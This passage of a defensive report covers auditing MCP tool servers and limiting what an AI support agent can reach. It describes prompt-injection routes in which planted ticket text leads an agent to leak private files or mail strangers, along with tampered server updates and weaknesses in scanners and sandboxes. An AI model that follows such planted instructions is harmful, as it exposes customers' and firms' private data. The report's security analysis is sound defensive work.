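| Source code added | 105 plausible, 3 partly plausible, 35 implausible |
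| Tool run with harmless inputs | 104 passed on outside text that could carry instructions |
| Controlled attack | 94 confirmed vulnerable |

Many scenarios failed because of details that a description rarely gives. For example, a tool might read a long comment but return only the comment's number, so the output can't carry an instruction.

Controlled attacks confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those 95. This recall of 98.9% is easier to achieve when a program flags many tools, and MCPSEC flagged 143, or about four in five. Flagging 143 tools at random would have caught about 77 of the vulnerable ones. A simpler approach, in which the same language model reviewed its own first answer, flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95. MCPSEC therefore flagged 45 more tools than the simpler approach and caught 13 more vulnerable ones. MCPSEC is the better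 choice for an operator with time to check every flagged tool, but one who can check only a few might do better with the shorter list.

These figures are not enough to calculate the rate of false alarms, because an unconfirmed tool may still be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues could not safely attack some tools, and others needed paid accounts. The definition of "vulnerable" is also broad, since it covers any tool that lets a stranger's text reach the model as a usable instruction, whether or not any model obeys it.

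The method also assumes that the descriptions are true. It can fill in likely details that a developer left out for brevity, but it cannot detect when a description is wrong.

### A capability, a vulnerability or a malicious act?

The three studies count different things, so their totals cannot be added or ranked. A capability is something a server can do, such as deleting files, and may be the reason someone installs it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody misuse a capability. A malicious act requires someone who means harm, like the developer who added the blind copy.

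mcp-sec-audit counts capabilities. Despite the word "over-privileged" in the paper's title, the program does not know what a server needs, so it cannot judge whether a capability is excessive. MCP-BiFlow and MCPSEC count vulnerabilities, but MCP-BiFlow's confirmed cases mostly let an outsider run code, while MCPSEC's let an outsider put words in front of a model. None of the three sets out to measure malice.

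An audit is unreliable if it treats ordinary access to files as evidence that a server has been compromised, and *VIPER-MCP* describes an earlier scanner that did this. Huang, Tang and colleagues found 787 servers that could use files although their main purpose was something else. They treated this only as a reason to look closer, because many programs save their settings or notes.

Exploitable flaws in servers appear to be much more common than suspicious wording in tool descriptions. Li and Gao scanned servers from four public directories with their own program and found 833 with exploitable flaws but only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. Scanners that read only descriptions are also poor at detecting tampering. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test in which a Cisco scanner flagged 15.9% of the cases with a tampered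 server and 16.3% of the cases it should have passed, so a warning from it was almost no evidence of tampering. The scanner missed changes made only in the code.

An audit that looks only for vulnerabilities and malicious acts will miss the cancelled visit, which is neither. To catch it, someone has to compare the server's actual behavior with its stated behavior, as the Fudan group's checker does with code.

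### Who should do the audit?

The operator knows the agent's credentials and connections better than any outside auditor, and the boiler firm's owner has good reason to want the truth. But he may be unable to read code, and he can test only on the live system, where a careless test of the delete tool could delete real files.

A registry could audit each server once so that thousands of firms wouldn't have to. But it has reasons to be lenient, because it benefits from having many listings and rejecting a server means arguing with its developer. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found registries neglecting much simpler checks. Four registries listed 212 servers whose owners had deleted the GitHub accounts behind them, so a stranger could register the same account name and take over the listing.

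Some registries do scan what they list. ClawHub, a registry of "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts for agents), uses three scanners. *After the Party* (2026) reports that, of the 61,990 skills all three had examined, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to the scanners' different purposes. One flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while another flagged only 6.8% of them but was much better at picking out merely suspicious ones. A "scanned" badge therefore means little unless it names the scanner and what that scanner looks for.

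The seller has the best access, including the code and the computers that run a remote service. But it loses sales if the audit goes badly, and it usually chooses what the audit covers. A buyer who receives a clean report can ask which version the auditor examined, which tools they called, what they left out and who paid for the audit.

An independent auditor has less reason to be lenient but often lacks access. Some servers have no public code, and Zhang and colleagues found that 6.4% of registry servers require a secret, such as a key, before anyone can connect. They could not test one Slack tool because it works only in paid workspaces and for users with the right role. Outsiders can test some remote servers over the internet, and *Exposed by Design* reports full tests of 414 out of 640. Such tests can reveal how a vendor has set up access control, which does not appear in the code.

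In all three studies, the people who built the program also designed its evaluation, so they had a stake in the results even if they were independent of the seller. Zhang and colleagues had at least two of their own team judge each flagged tool, and the judges agreed 83.3% of the time before discussing their differences. That is a reasonable precaution, but a repeat by people with no stake in the program would be stronger evidence. Companies that sell scanners also have a stake, because a scanner is easier to sell if it finds problems.

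For the boiler firm, it would make sense for the vendor to state in writing what each tool changes and for an outsider, under a confidentiality agreement, to check that statement against the code.

### What an audit of version 1 says about version 2

An audit is evidence about the code the auditor examined. If a new version changes ten lines, an auditor can often read those lines, see which tools use them and keep the other findings. If the auditor has no copy of either version, the old audit is only a reason to expect similar behaviour from the same developer.

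Developers often change a server's tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a set of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. An operator cannot rely on a registry to show these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which examined 37,160 updates between consecutive published versions, notes that the registry keeps no history of tool definitions.

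An unchanged version number is weak evidence that a server still behaves as it did before. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different answers than on the first day, although no server's recorded version had changed. A different answer does not prove that the server's code changed, and in one further case the cause was a change on the researchers' own machine. But an operator who compared only version numbers would have had no reason to investigate.

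For a local server, the auditor can record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The hash should also cover the libraries that the server uses, because a change in a library can change how the server behaves. For example, the leak in Anthropic's Git server happened partly because a library function did not check whether a file was inside the project. For a remote server, the owner can repeat a few harmless tests each month, such as deleting a dummy file.

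*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), based on 89 days of measurements, finds that an operator with many servers will miss too many changed descriptions by re-auditing only the servers that have changed often. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved, and also checking every server at regular intervals.

### What call logs add after deployment

Once deployed, the agent tests the server through ordinary use, on real tickets, with the real account and on every day of the year. A log of its tool calls will eventually include the rare ticket with a visit attached, which the sandbox tests didn't cover.

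The log of MCP calls would still show only that `close_ticket` returned "resolved". To find the cancellation, the owner has to compare the log with records that the ticket server does not control, such as the change history of the firm's calendar. If a dozen visits each disappeared within a second of a ticket closing, the tool is the likely cause. He can confirm this by booking a dummy visit and closing its ticket.

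If a server runs on the firm's own machine, the operating system can also record which files the server opens and which addresses it contacts. These records are hard to interpret. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested a standard set of rules on them and found that the rules flagged harmless activity, whereas the Cisco scanner had missed most of the tampering. If the server is remote, the vendor holds the equivalent records and decides whether to share them.

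A clean log is modest evidence of safety. If 1,000 calls produce no detectable harm, and future calls resemble past ones, the true rate of harm per call is probably below about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a week could still cause up to three harmful effects a week. The estimate fails if something new triggers harm, such as a date, an update or an unusual customer ticket. A log also doesn't show what a tool could have done if the agent had called it differently, so a delete tool that the agent has never used will look harmless.

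Keeping logs also creates a risk, because a full record of the support agent's calls contains customers' addresses and complaints, and perhaps the price list. The owner has to decide who may read the record and how long to keep it, and should store it in a folder that the agent's own file server cannot reach.

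## Can an agent be built so that its full reach is known?

An audit is an attempt to discover what a finished server does. The boiler firm's owner could instead build the agent so that some effects are impossible, whatever its model decides and whatever its servers' code contains. In the 1970s, computer scientists were working out when such a guarantee is possible on computers shared by many people.

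### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* separates two things that people often mean by "access". A program's permissions are the actions it may perform directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions haven't changed.

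Checking only Bob's permissions will miss this, because his authority also depends on how Alice behaves. The boiler firm's customers are in Bob's position. They can't log in to the file server, but the agent that reads their tickets can open the price list and write to customers. A list of an agent's tools and tokens mostly records its permissions, not the authority that makes up its capability surface.

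### Why no procedure works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked a question about permissions alone: can a given right ever reach someone who doesn't have it? They modelled a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing to protect. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. This one lets the owner of a file share it:

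```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

Other commands remove rights, or add or delete rows and columns. The system leaks a right if some sequence of commands would put that right in a cell that didn't have it. Owners often share files on purpose, so before testing for leaks, an analyst removes from the table anyone trusted not to pass the right on.

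Harrison and his co-authors proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time by fixed rules. It was already known that no procedure can predict, for every such machine, whether it will reach a given final state. The proof shows that an access table can imitate any of these machines:

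1. Each row stands for one cell of the tape, and an "own" right links it to the next.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the row holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the row where the head is.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for one state and one symbol and replaces them.
4. If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new row.

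The final state is also a right, and it enters the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

Despite this result, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for deciding whether a system is safe when each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. Safety can also be decided for any system in which no command can create new rows or columns, but this may take impractically long. According to Miller and Shapiro, people often misread the 1976 paper as proof that nobody can ever decide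 whether a system is safe.

### A system that a computer can check quickly

In the same year, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model, in which the time needed to decide such a question grows only in proportion to the system's size. The model represents a system as a network of points joined by arrows labeled with rights. Some points are active, such as users, and others are passive, such as files. Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* gives four rules for changing the network.

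| Rule | What an active point can do |
|---|---|
| Take | Copy any right held by a point over which it has the "take" right |
| Grant | Give any right it holds to a point over which it has the "grant" right |
| Create | Make a new point and hold rights over it |
| Remove | Give up a right it holds |

Rights can spread only along arrows labelled "take" or "grant". A computer can check whether a clerk could ever read the payroll file by looking for a suitable path between the clerk and someone who can already read it. Creating new points doesn't connect parts of the network that were separate before, so the method works however many points users create.

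Bishop shows that a computer can answer the same question about information just as quickly. Information can spread without anyone gaining a right. For example, if one user can write to a file that another can read, the second can learn what the first knows. This is closer to the boiler firm's problem, because the price list reached a customer who never gained any right to it.

The take-grant model is quick to check because its rules are crude. A user who may grant rights to a colleague can pass on any right she holds, and the rules can't include conditions such as a manager's approval. The check also assumes that every user along the path cooperates, so a positive result shows only that a leak is possible.

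### What carries over to agents

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the negative result to agents that can run any program. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the dangerous program will run, a checker has to predict whether the harmless one will ever finish, and no procedure can do that for every program. Franco and Gershenson also prove that any program that labels every agent either safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one agent.

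Limits on running time and memory make the problem solvable in principle. But Franco and Gershenson report that it is then PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as the problem for access tables that cannot grow. No known method for such problems stays fast as they get larger.

A related proof in *SoK* (2025) shows that no checker can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever attempt something outside a fixed set of permissions. But an operator can often block such attempts without predicting them. If the agent's login cannot change the payroll folder, no program the agent runs under that login can change it either, so the operator doesn't have to recognise which programs are dangerous.

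The owner therefore cannot get a program that takes any agent with a command line and lists exactly what it will do. If he restricts the agent's tools and permissions enough, he can reliably determine whether the agent can do particular things, such as change payroll.

The take-grant theorem doesn't apply directly to MCP servers, because their code can do things the four rules don't allow. But an operator can use the same method by allowing access to spread in only a few fixed ways and then searching the possible paths.

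### Upper and lower bounds

Let $S$ be the effects that somebody has seen an agent cause, $C$ the effects it can cause, and $P$ the effects that its permissions do not rule out. Then:

$$S \subseteq C \subseteq P$$

Testing gives $S$, a lower bound on what the agent can do. Listing everything the permissions allow gives $P$, an upper bound. Miller and Shapiro describe such an upper bound as giving a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If changing payroll is outside $P$, the agent can't do it, but if it is inside $P$ and no test has shown it, the owner doesn't know whether the agent can do it.

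The count of 30 leak routes for the support agent was meant as an upper bound on one kind of harm. It overstates what the agent will do because it includes routes that a model may never follow, like the one that never worked for Zhao and colleagues. Tests understate what the agent will do because they leave cases out. For example, an auditor who closes only tickets with no engineer's visit attached won't see what happens when a ticket has one.

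An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can tighten the upper bound. For example, if the mail server's code can send only to addresses in the customer database, the analyst can rule out every route to a stranger. The owner then has to trust that code, but it may be short enough for someone to check. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined such bounds, separating what is possible now from what may become possible later.

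An upper bound based on tool descriptions may be too low. Nobody reading the description of `close_ticket` would include cancelled visits in $P$. The bound is reliable only if it is based on what the logins, the operating system and the network allow.

### The same tools with a stronger model

If the owner replaces the agent's model and changes nothing else, $P$ stays the same. But the agent may now complete tasks that it couldn't before, so tests run on the old model become a worse guide to what it can do.

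*MCP-Atlas* (2026) introduced a benchmark that shows this. It has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Most tasks need three to six tool calls, usually to more than one server. For each task, the model is given 10 to 25 tools, including several plausible ones that it doesn't need. Another model then scores the answer against a list of facts, and the task is passed if the score is at least 75%.

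Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, reports these results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Claude Opus | Tasks passed | GPT | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 69.8% | 5.1 | 50.1% |
| 4.6 | 76.8% | 5.2 | 67.6% |
| 4.7 | 79.1% | 5.4 | 70.6% |
| 4.8 | 82.2% | 5.5 | 75.3% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 5.6 Sol | 81.8% |

Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score on the list at 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2%. The margins of error are about two points, so the two may be equally good.

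Weak models can make an agent look safer than it is. Scale AI found that in 36% of failed tasks, on average, the model had called no tools. An operator who tested an agent with such a model might see no harmful effects only because the model didn't use its tools.

The limits set on a model may also affect what it can do. Under earlier rules, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of the tasks, according to Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*. In April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge, added retries after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. The same model now scores 69.8%, though some of that gain may come from the new judge rather than the looser limit.

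These scores measure how well models combine tools to answer questions, not how often they cause harm. A stronger model may also be better at resisting planted instructions, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The models also ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the differences. Still, after changing the model, the owner shouldn't rely on tests of the old one. He should add model changes to the events in his capability record that call for a new check.

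### Fewer tools and narrower ones

The simplest way to lower the upper bound on an agent's reach is a fixed tool list. The host shows the model only the tools on the owner's list and refuses calls to any others. If a vendor adds a tool, the agent can't use it until the owner approves it. A tool that searches a catalogue and runs whatever it finds doesn't belong on the list unless the owner is willing to approve the whole catalogue.

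The tools on the list should also be narrow. If the agent needs a command line only to restart the office printer, the owner can replace `run_command` with a tool that can only restart the printer.

Miller and Shapiro explain why the form of a tool's inputs matters, using two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the `cp` program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second command, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens the two files and hands them to `cat`. In practice, `cat` runs with all the user's access, but it could do this job with access to only those two files.

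The same idea works for mail. A general `send_email` tool accepts any address the model supplies. A `reply_to_ticket` tool could accept only a ticket number and some text, and the server would look up the customer's address. The agent would then have no way to write to a stranger, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction to do so. It could still send the customer the wrong text.

### Credentials for one task

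*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to the user's current goal and making its access to tools temporary and revocable. When a clerk opens ticket 812, for example, a small program outside the model could issue a token that expires after 15 minutes and opens only that ticket and that customer's contract. If the agent followed an instruction in the ticket to fetch another customer's contract, the file server would refuse the request.

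The difficulty is deciding which permissions a task needs. If the model requests them, a planted instruction can influence the request. If the clerk chooses them, she has another prompt to click through. A fixed rule that ties the token to the ticket number avoids both problems, but it works only for tasks that follow a regular pattern.

### Pinning versions by their hash

An update can turn a narrow tool into a broad one. To prevent this, the owner can pin each local server by the hash, or fingerprint, of its files. A reviewer checks a version and records the hash of the package and its libraries. Each time the host starts the server, a launcher recalculates the hash and runs the server only if it matches the recorded one. A firm that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have run the harmful update.

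Shen and colleagues list related remedies, including packages that computers fetch by fingerprint instead of by name, and cryptographic signatures on tool lists. A signature shows who published something but not whether it is harmless, so if a trusted developer turned dishonest, the harmful version would still have a valid signature.

A firm cannot access the code of a remote server, but it can record a hash of the server's tool list. This would reveal a reworded description, but not new code behind the same description. For private data, the NSA advises running a local copy of the server where possible, which would also let the firm pin the code.

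Pinning a tool to one version can block fixes as well as unwanted changes. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code on the tester's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, so a firm that had pinned an older version would have kept the flaw. A firm that pins versions has to review updates promptly, or it may keep running software with flaws that have already been fixed.

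### Permissions enforced outside the model

A permission manifest is a file that lists what a server may do. For a server that only looks up boiler manuals, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "manuals",
  "may_read": ["/srv/manuals"],
  "may_write": [],
  "may_connect_to": [],
  "may_start_programs": false
}
```

This resembles MCP's annotations, but annotations are only the developer's description of a tool. With a manifest, the operating system blocks anything the manifest doesn't list. If the server's code tries to upload a manual, the connection fails, whether the developer added the upload by mistake or on purpose.

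The enforcement has to come from outside the model. An instruction such as "never open the payroll folder" is useful guidance, but a model can misunderstand it or follow a different instruction it finds in a ticket. The NSA recommends existing security systems, such as AppArmor and SELinux on Linux and AppContainers on Windows. It also recommends a filtering proxy, a program that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

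The NSA gives no figures for how much harm these measures prevent or how much useful work they block. The sandbox test of Anthropic's Git server by Huang, Tang and colleagues is encouraging, but it covered only one server and one flaw.

A manifest also leaves open everything it permits, including a blind copy sent through the approved mail service.

### Redesigning the support agent

Suppose the owner cuts the support agent from 19 tools to six. The agent keeps two that read tickets, one that adds an internal note, two that read files and one that sends mail to customers. It can no longer delete files or close tickets, so it can't cancel an engineer's visit by accident. The clerks now close tickets themselves.

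| Design | Read outside text | Read private files | Send data out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent, 19 tools | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 |
| Six tools, owner's token | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Six tools, token for manuals only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |

The shorter list removes 26 of the 30 routes, but the two file tools still use the owner's token, so each of the four remaining routes can reach payroll. The new token makes the larger difference because it lets the file tools open only manuals that the firm would gladly show a customer. It also stops the accidental leak of the price list, which could happen without a planted instruction. If customers often ask about prices, the owner can put a public price list in the same folder.

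The zero in the last row doesn't cover leaks from the tickets themselves. If the two ticket tools also count as reading private data, there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. A customer could write a ticket that leads the agent to read somebody else's ticket and mail it to him. The owner can block this with a token that opens only the current ticket and a reply tool that writes only to the customer who sent that ticket. The owner should also keep internal notes out of what the agent can read, because they may contain remarks the customer isn't meant to see.

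### Splitting the work between two agents

An agent needs private files to answer some questions, such as whether a customer's contract covers a repair. The owner could divide this work between two agents. The front-desk agent reads tickets and sends replies but can't open private files. The office agent reads private files but never sees a ticket and can't send anything outside the firm.

| Arrangement | Front-desk agent | Office agent | Routes in total |
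|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange between them | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Free exchange of text | Reads tickets, sends mail | Reads private files | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

If the agents can send each other text, all four routes become possible again, each with two extra steps. The front-desk agent reads a ticket and passes the request to the office agent, which looks up the file and replies. The front-desk agent then mails the answer. Neither agent has gained a permission. The office agent is in Alice's position, and the front-desk agent is in Bob's.

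The agents can pass the text without a direct connection. If the office agent can add notes to a ticket and the front-desk agent can read them, the notes carry the text, as the shared file does in Bishop's model. So the owner has to look for any folder, calendar or database that one agent can write to and the other can read.

Franco and Gershenson report a general version of this problem, in which agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), one agent often divides a task among others, which may delegate parts of it again. An operator should therefore count the routes across the whole group rather than agent by agent.

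Zhao and colleagues trace the leaks they demonstrated to two weaknesses: text from outside can steer later tool calls, and tools have more access than the task needs. Splitting the agents deals with the first only if text from a ticket can't reach the agent that reads private files, and narrower access tokens deal with the second.

The two agents can still work together if the owner restricts what passes between them. The front-desk agent might send only a contract number, and the office agent might return only "covered" or "not covered". Restricting only the answers would not be enough, because an outsider who could choose the questions could work out a salary below £100,000, to the nearest pound, from 17 yes-or-no answers. If the only possible question is whether a contract covers a repair, the worst that can happen is that somebody learns about another customer's contract.

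### What narrow designs give up

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from jobs that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a clerk notices several complaints about the same boiler and wonders whether one faulty part explains them. An agent with a command line could write a short program to compare 400 old tickets with the parts records. The six-tool agent can't do this, and its owner could hardly have foreseen the need for a tool that does.

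*MCP-Atlas* also tests this flexibility. The vast majority of its tasks need tools from several servers, and in about a third, the right next step depends on an earlier result. The researchers designed the tasks this way, so they don't show how often ordinary office work needs this flexibility. But agents that couldn't pass text between servers would fail most of the tasks. The growing popularity of general-purpose tools suggests that many people value this flexibility more than a short, predictable list of effects.

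Narrow tools also cost money. Somebody has to write `reply_to_ticket` and update it when the ticket system changes, and a firm of thirty people may not employ a programmer. If the agent keeps failing at reasonable requests, a clerk may connect another server without telling anyone, and the owner will then know less than before about what the firm's agents can do.

The owner can use different designs for different work. He could run a second agent with a command line inside a container that has no network connection, and give it copies of the tickets and parts records it needs. He wouldn't know what programs it might write, but he would know which data they could reach. In terms of the bounds, he makes $P$ small instead of trying to predict $C$.

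This depends on the container being as closed as he thinks. In the cybersecurity tests that Irregular ran for several AI developers, specialists were wrong for months about how closed the container was. Miller and Shapiro also note that their analysis covers models of systems, not real implementations, and leaves out hidden channels through which programs might communicate. Even a reliable "no" from such an analysis therefore still needs to be tested on the actual machine.

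The clerk could then read the second agent's findings and decide what to tell customers. If the firm later lets an agent send such findings itself, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* suggests the approval prompt should show what the action will actually do, including the recipients and any attachment, instead of just asking whether to continue. The clerk would then at least have a chance to notice that the attachment is the internal price list.
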